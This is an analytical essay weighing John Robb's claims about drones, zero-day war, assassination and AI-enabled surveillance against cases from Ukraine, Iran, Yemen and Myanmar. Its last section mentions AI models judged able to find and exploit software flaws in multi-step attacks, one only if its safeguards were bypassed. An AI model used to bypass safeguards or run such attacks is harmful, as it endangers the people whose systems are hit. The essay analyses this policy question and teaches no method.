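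### Who controls the Strait of Hormuz?

Robb wrote on 15 July that Iran had "undisputed control" of the Strait of Hormuz. Eleven commodity vessels crossed that day and three the next, compared with a daily average of 125 before the war, according to MarineLink's *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping* (2026). But the United States was also blockading Iranian shipping, and two ships that left by Iran's preferred route had to stop in the Gulf of Oman, where the blockade began.

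The US was also helping other countries ship their oil out through the strait. Iran had mined the shipping lanes in the middle, which left one route near its own coast and another near Oman's. MarineLink's *Shipping Companies Turn Down US-Guided Military Transit Through Hormuz* (2026) describes how US forces used helicopters and drones to guide tankers along the Omani side. Shipping companies began to avoid these guided transits after attacks on five ships in a little over a week.

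Public ship counts understate this traffic because many tankers switch off their transponders, the devices that broadcast a ship's position. Bloomberg's *U.S. Counts Far More Hormuz Ship Transits Than Commercial Tracking Data Shows* (2026) reported an American count of nearly 1,000 crossings in two months, or about 16 a day. Hilotin's *1,300 commercial vessels transited Strait of Hormuz since May 2026* reported that US Central Command said in August it had helped 1,300 vessels carry 660 million barrels since May. If that covers about a hundred days, that is 6.6 million barrels a day, or a third of the pre-war flow. The figure comes from a combatant, but it supports Glenn Reynolds's old objection that the victims of systems disruption reroute and repair.

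Neither side has won since. Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described frozen talks and a continuing US blockade in mid-November. On 4 December, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, according to *Iran security chief* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Naval strategists would call Iran's achievement sea denial, because it can make the water too dangerous for most others but can't use it freely itself. Ghosh reports that Iran also charges tolls in the strait, so it has gained revenue as well as the power to obstruct. Still, Robb's March forecast that Iran only needed to make the passage risky describes the situation better than his July claim.

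Robb was also too quick to use Trump as his example of an attacker who withdraws. In late July, Trump called off a 13-day bombing campaign and four days later promised Iran a "beating". In early December he said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

### Other explanations for the two stalemates

Drones make attacking more dangerous. Noahpinion's *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone entrepreneur, on a Russian soldier who shot down about seven FPV drones with a shotgun before another drone killed him. Azhnyuk presents him as a rare exception and doubts that lasers will soon do better. Vernon says Ukraine's larger, eight-rotor bombers have also played a key part in keeping Russian armour away from the front.

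It is unclear how much of each stalemate would remain without drones. In Ukraine's failed offensive of 2023, the weaker country was the one attacking. In an essay reposted by the blog plawiuk (2023), the military analyst Franz-Stefan Gady blamed the failure on Russia's layered defences and willingness to take heavy losses, as well as poorly coordinated Ukrainian attacks and late deliveries of Western weapons. He thought the popular claim that drones had made attacks almost impossible needed qualifying. Minefields and trenches stopped the offensive at a time when drones were much less common than they are now.

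Russia's own weaknesses also helped Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mobilisation filled gaps in the Russian army but did not restore its ability to attack, and that its tactics remained rigid. Artillery mattered on both sides. In 2022, Ukraine fired almost as many 155-millimetre shells in a day as the United States made in a month, according to CSIS's *Introduction*, an essay on modern warfare from an American think tank. Ukraine could not have kept that up without foreign supplies. Even its bomber drones usually communicate through Starlink, an American company's satellite network, so Western help is both part of the drone campaign and another possible explanation for its results.

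Jajcay, the Slovak volunteer, criticised small drones most directly in a 2025 War on the Rocks article, "I fought in Ukraine and here's why FPV drones kind of suck". About 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit their target, and most of those hit something another weapon had already struck. A mortar could often have done the same job more cheaply. Better guidance has since overcome much of the jamming he complained about, so the hit rate is probably out of date. His comparison with mortars is harder to dismiss because it concerns what drones add to the weapons an army already has.

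Russia has drones too, and CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* describes electronic warfare and drones advancing together, without the rapid breakthroughs of earlier wars. If drones mainly help whoever is defending, they protect Russian gains as well as Ukrainian cities. That would explain a stalemate, but it wouldn't favor the weaker country.

In the Gulf, geography and older weapons probably mattered more than drones. Iran sits beside a narrow strait that carried a fifth of the world's oil, and Iranian mines closed the main lanes and pushed ships towards the coasts. Drones then made the remaining routes dangerous, at a cost Iran could sustain even after losing most of its navy. A weaker country without such a chokepoint would have to attack its enemy's economy directly, as Ukraine does by striking Russian oil, but those strikes have not yet persuaded Putin to stop the war.

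## Does autonomy favour small groups or states?

Ukraine and Iran are weaker than their enemies, but both have armies, factories and tax revenue. Robb built his theory around groups that have none of these, and it implies that cheap, accurate drones should help such groups most. Yet he has also warned since 2011 that the same machines could let a handful of officials dominate a population. Both could be true, since a technology can strengthen people at both extremes at the expense of everyone in between. But the evidence that drones favour small groups is weaker than Robb suggests.

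Others share Robb's view that precision strike is spreading. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, uses the phrase "precise mass" for weapons that are both accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers, and he expects militant groups as well as small states to have them. A paper from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, likewise predicts that non-state groups will get cheap, long-range autonomous weapons. It describes biological weapons as still mostly beyond their reach, although Robb once expected those to come first.

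### The zero-day war

Robb's most ambitious scenario for a small force is the zero-day war, named after software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has had a day to fix them. Robb (2025) explains the idea in *Inching Towards a Zero-Day War*, an essay that first appeared in February 2024. A few people, hidden machines or pieces of malware spend months or years infiltrating a country, using mostly commercial technology. Then they strike the critical points of its energy, transport and communications networks all at once. Robb expects this attack, the systempunkt on a national scale, to paralyse the country for days or weeks.

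He accepts that this would not win a war by itself. It could open the way for an invasion, delay a country's response to a war elsewhere, or provoke that country into an overreaction that damages it further. In his example, China invades Taiwan, the United States starts to mobilise, and a sudden attack on American networks stops the mobilisation. The attackers leave within days. By the time the networks are running again, Taiwan has fallen, and Washington gives up, partly because it doesn't want to admit that its own border policy let the attackers in.

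The ending is the least convincing part. Surprise attacks on American soil in 1941 and 2001 led to long wars, and Robb himself lists overreaction as a likely result of a zero-day attack. He doesn't explain why this attack would lead to surrender instead.

The border premise is also weak. Robb wrote that an undefended southern border had let eight million people enter illegally in three years. That number looks like a count of the times officials stopped someone at the border, which includes people they turned back and repeat attempts. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of the threat, because by Robb's own account a zero-day war needs only a small number of infiltrators. Infiltrators can also enter legally, as the September 11 hijackers did on visas. Illegal crossings fell steeply in 2025, but that is little reason to think the American power grid became much safer that year.

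The teams are small, but they need state backing because the plan requires years of sustained funding and usually an army ready to exploit the chaos. This is the larger problem with reading it as a theory of small groups.

### Closeness and assassination

In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives hidden in the pagers of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands, including civilians. In *Disrupting Everything*, Robb (2024) generalised from the attack that the closer an explosion is to something vulnerable, the smaller it needs to be. The same applies to drones, because accuracy can replace explosive power. He expects autonomy to strengthen the effect by letting a drone pick one person out of a crowd.

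Getting close to a target does reduce the explosive needed, but getting close is itself difficult. Israel could use less explosive against Hezbollah because it had penetrated the group's supply chain, which took an intelligence service. Autonomy would make small groups stronger here only if software replaced much of that intelligence work. Recognising a face is a small part of it, because the attacker also has to know where the person will be.

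In March 2026, days into the Iran war, Robb predicted that drone assassinations would become a common and accepted way of settling disputes. He argued that the prohibition on killing national leaders had collapsed, that nearly anyone could now kill one, and that in most cases nobody would respond. But Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, so other governments may be less willing to kill leaders than he expects.

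Private killers have so far shown little interest in drones. The best-known case is still a failed attempt to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018. In April 2026 Robb listed five attacks and attempted attacks on Donald Trump and his allies since July 2024, including the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. All five attackers brought guns. Rifles are easy to buy in the United States and most people can learn to use one, so few assassins need a drone. That could change as protection against gunmen improves, but nine months after the prediction, states still carry out most drone assassinations.

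### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, seemed to vindicate Robb when it launched small drones from inside Russia at several air bases that housed strategic bombers. *From Autonomy to Swarms* (Kallenborn and Sullivan, 2025) puts the number of drones at 117. Two weeks later Robb published a brief, *Zero-Day Warfare Is Here*, which cited this operation and Israel's attack on Iran that month as proof, and described such warfare as "proving decisive".

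The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, or 34 per cent of Russia's strategic bombers. The United States estimated that 20 were damaged, 10 of them beyond repair. The published summary of Kallenborn and Sullivan's article applies the 34 per cent to the American count, but it fits only the Ukrainian one, because Russia had roughly 120 strategic bombers. On the American count, Ukraine damaged about a sixth of them and destroyed about a twelfth.

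That is still an extraordinary result for 117 small drones. It wasn't decisive, since Russia was still fighting more than a year later. It also wasn't a zero-day war as Robb defines one, because Ukraine hit bombers and left Russia's power, transport and communications running. Israel's operation doesn't fit his definition any better. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes drones that Israel had placed inside Iran beforehand working alongside its most advanced fighter aircraft, and compares them to the Second World War saboteurs who weakened targets for regular forces. No guerrilla group has such aircraft. Israel's operation wasn't decisive either, since Israel was at war with Iran again by the following February.

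The military analyst Ben Connable argues in *Putting Operation Spider's Web in Context* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that the Ukrainian raid did not change warfare at all. Raiders have attacked airfields since the 1940s. One history counts 645 ground attacks between 1940 and the early 1990s, which destroyed 843 aircraft and damaged 1,207, or about three aircraft per attack. The United States estimated that Spider's Web hit 20 aircraft, which would be five per base if the drones hit four bases. In December 1941, a British captain and four men destroyed 37 aircraft at a single Libyan airfield. In 1964, Vietnamese insurgents with six mortars destroyed five American bombers at Bien Hoa and damaged 15, the same total as the American estimate for Spider's Web.

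Connable thinks commandos could have destroyed far more bombers than the drones did, and says Ukraine accepted less damage in return for lower risk. But lower risk is a large part of the advantage Robb claims for drones. In a post from November 2011, which survives as Freedom Guide's *Drones and US Internal Security* (2011), he argued that governments had long held back from cross-border raids for fear of having men captured, and that drones removed this fear. Connable grants that Ukraine could hardly risk elite troops so far from home, which makes it likely that there would have been no raid without drones.

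Robb disagrees with Kallenborn and Sullivan less than it appears. Kallenborn and Sullivan warn American police and homeland security officials that terrorists and criminals are increasingly able to launch large numbers of drones with some autonomy. But they think an attack as complex as Spider's Web would be quite difficult for a non-state group. Obtaining the drones was easier than preparing the attack in secret. Zelensky said the preparation took more than a year and a half, and few armed groups can run a secret operation inside an enemy country for that long without an informer or an arrest.

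### The Houthis, and groups with less help

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls northwestern Yemen, are Robb's favourite example of a small force closing a trade route. They began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Robb has said their drones turned the Suez Canal into "a ghost town" and an "empty parking lot". Those descriptions are exaggerated, since roughly 36 ships a day still used the canal in 2024. That was about half the 2023 number, and the drop was a disaster for Egypt, which relies partly on the tolls.

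The Houthis' attacks on ships still achieved a remarkable result, which American and British bombing failed to reverse. But the Houthis are a poor test of what a small group can do, because in most respects they are a government, though one that other governments don't recognise. They hold Yemen's capital and a long stretch of coast, collect taxes from millions of people, and receive weapons and parts from Iran. They also used ballistic and cruise missiles in the attacks.

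Groups with less backing have used drones for a decade, mostly at short range. The Islamic State flew armed quadcopters in Iraq by 2016, according to Small Wars Journal. Syrian rebels attacked a Russian air base several times in 2018. Mexican cartels have bombed rivals, soldiers and villages from the air since about 2021. In August 2025, about a dozen police officers were killed when Colombian guerrillas used a drone in an attack on a police helicopter. This attack comes closest to Robb's idea of superempowerment, because helicopters cost millions and had long been one of the state's main advantages over the guerrillas.

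Myanmar is the best test, because its rebels fight a real army with no great power supplying them. They took to commercial drones early, and in late 2023 drones helped them overrun many of the army's outposts. Connable notes that they routinely attack the ruling junta's air bases. The junta responded by improving its airfield defences, with Indian help, and by buying large numbers of drones, mostly from China. It has since recovered some of the lost ground. Conscription and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped it, but the rebels lost their lead in drones once the army bought the same machines.

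Robb's theory of open-source warfare does not easily explain how armies can catch up with insurgents. He argued in 2005 that insurgents learn faster than an army's procurement office, and in Myanmar they did. But each side can copy the other, and an army that starts two years later can still overtake the insurgents because it has a national budget.

### Defences and Chinese parts

In January 2012 Robb thought defence against drones was close to hopeless. Free North Carolina's *Drones of your own* (2012) reproduces a post in which he argued that missiles cost too much to stop a swarm, lasers lacked power and range, and guns could not reach far enough. He thought a defender could only dig in, or own drones that could do at least as much damage as the defender was worth as a target. The second option is what he called drone deterrence 14 years later.

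Robb was right about the price of missiles but too pessimistic about everything else. Ukraine has cheap interceptor drones, and Connable points to airfields in Iraq and Yemen that layered defences have protected. Such defences favour states, which can pay for them, though no state can afford to protect every power line and public figure. Small groups keep one advantage from Robb's 2012 scheme, which is that deterrence doesn't work on them. A government can't threaten retaliation against a cell it hasn't found, as it can against Tehran.

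Supply is a bigger constraint. Robb assumes that China will keep selling drone parts to anyone, but his own theory suggests that relying on one country's factories for cheap drones is risky, because it creates a very large hub whose disruption would affect everyone who depends on it. This hardly matters for a single attack, since a cell can buy a few drones in a shop. But an insurgency that loses thousands of drones a month needs a steady flow of parts, and China can slow that flow or favour the other side, as the Myanmar rebels have found.

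Autonomy itself, as distinct from low prices, helps both small groups and states, but unequally. A drone that needs no skilled pilot or radio link lets a cell do more with fewer members, which also means fewer possible informers. But armies have a larger surplus of drones over pilots. Suppose a cell has ten drones and two pilots, while an army has a million drones and ten thousand pilots. If every drone could fly itself, the cell could launch five times as many at once and the army a hundred times as many.

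Robb's recent writing has moved in the same direction, though he might not put it this way. In the 2024 essay, Taiwan fell while its protector was paralysed. *The Great Powers Respond* (Robb, 2026), published in August, treats Taiwan as a future drone hedgehog that might deter China by itself. The examples there are all countries (Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan), and his writing about guerrilla groups using the idea is behind the paywall.

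### Cheap repression

Robb's darker view starts from the American drone campaign in Pakistan. In the November 2011 post he observed that a few people in Washington could run a killing field around the clock for very little money and control it in detail, down to the decision to kill. The CIA was carrying out "signature strikes", which targeted groups of men because they behaved like militants, without always knowing who they were. The president had a list of people to assassinate and could add American citizens to it without going to court.

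He expected these methods to spread to Mexico, Central America and North Africa, and then, after an economic collapse, to the United States. A mildly radical Facebook post might put its author on the list. He predicted 100 drones for every citizen, or about 34 billion for today's US population. If he meant one drone for every 100 citizens, the United States would need 3.4 million. The factories to make that many now exist, though not in the United States; he says Ukraine makes about twice that number in a year.

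Nothing like it has happened inside the United States. The closest parallel abroad is the American campaign against boats accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. It began in September 2025 and has killed people without trial.

C4SS's *Bring on the Drones!*, an essay from an anarchist think tank, answered Robb at about that time. It argued that Washington had only an early adopter's advantage. Once prices fell, resistance movements would make drones in garage workshops, and the most decentralised side would beat the most centralised one. The American monopoly did end, much as the essay predicted. But garage workshops mostly assemble Chinese parts, and the decentralised forces that have gained the most belong to governments that learned to spread out their launch sites.

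Since then Robb has worried less about drones and more about surveillance software. He uses the name "the Long Night" for a surveillance network that enforces one approved way of thinking. In 2021 he told Kennelly, in *the dark side of the global village*, that the greatest danger to democracy came from networked corporations. In December 2025 he described a "surveillance-state-as-a-service" in which AI would first censor every conversation, then limit what other AIs may discuss, and finally give each person an AI "minder" to profile, score and punish them. He ties this to a partisan forecast that the Democrats will win in 2028 and force Elon Musk to give up control of X, but the danger doesn't depend on that forecast, because any government could buy the service.

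In early 2026, on the Trust Revolution podcast episode *Total Surveillance Is One Switch Away*, Robb said that a very small group could watch and manipulate a billion people in real time. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for some 16 million people, or about one for every 180. At that ratio, watching a billion people would require more than five million employees, not counting informers. AI can already do much of the reading and listening that Stasi officers did, so Robb is right that surveillance now takes far fewer people. But his claim that the system needs only a switch goes too far, because governments would still have to combine data held by different companies and agencies, and somebody would still have to make the arrests.

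Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons could reduce that need. In *The Fall of the Republic*, an essay from May 2026, Robb describes how Rome depended on landowning farmers who fought in its armies, until the rich replaced them with slaves. Rome then recruited landless men, who were more loyal to their generals than to the Republic. Robb offers this as a model for an economy in which a few people own the AI workers. The model also applies to autonomous weapons, because a government that needs fewer citizens to fight for it has less reason to keep their consent. Small groups gain nothing comparable from autonomy, which is the best argument that the technology favours those already in power.

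### Who gets the best AI?

If autonomy is that valuable, access to it becomes a political question. According to Robb's *Locking Down Autonomy*, the American AI company Anthropic released two models in June 2026. Fable 5 had safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 lacked those limits and was for trusted partners. The US government judged that both could find and exploit software flaws at great speed, in attacks of up to 32 steps, though Fable only if someone bypassed its safeguards. It barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic then shut off access for everyone, and by the end of the month about 100 organisations vetted by the government had regained access to Mythos.

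Robb thinks security was a lesser motive than keeping the benefits of autonomous AI with incumbent elites, though he makes the full case for this only to subscribers. He accuses the heads of AI companies of exaggerating the danger so that the government would shut out competitors, especially those who give their models away. In February he had written hopefully about his stove repairman, who had built an AI agent that finds faults, looks up manuals and prices spare parts. People like him lose the most if only large organisations are allowed to use the best models.

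Yet Robb's own work contains a good case for limiting early access to the model. One of the three ways into a country in his zero-day war is software that embeds itself in critical systems and waits. A model that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them would let people do this who never could before, which is a dangerous form of superempowerment. Letting a limited group use the model first gives defenders time to find and fix the same flaws. Even if Anthropic profits from the warning, it may still be right, and Anthropic was the first business to lose sales because of it.

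The list of 100 gave its members an advantage that smaller firms lacked, so the limits could have served both security and incumbents. How long the limits last is a fair test of whether security or the incumbents' advantage mattered more. Anthropic had publicly released a later version of Fable by November. Robb would reply that the advantage from even a short head start grows, because the most skilled users keep learning while others wait. But he also expects AI to become a commodity, and the best freely downloadable models are already only months behind. A delay of a few months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, but too short to secure an elite's position.
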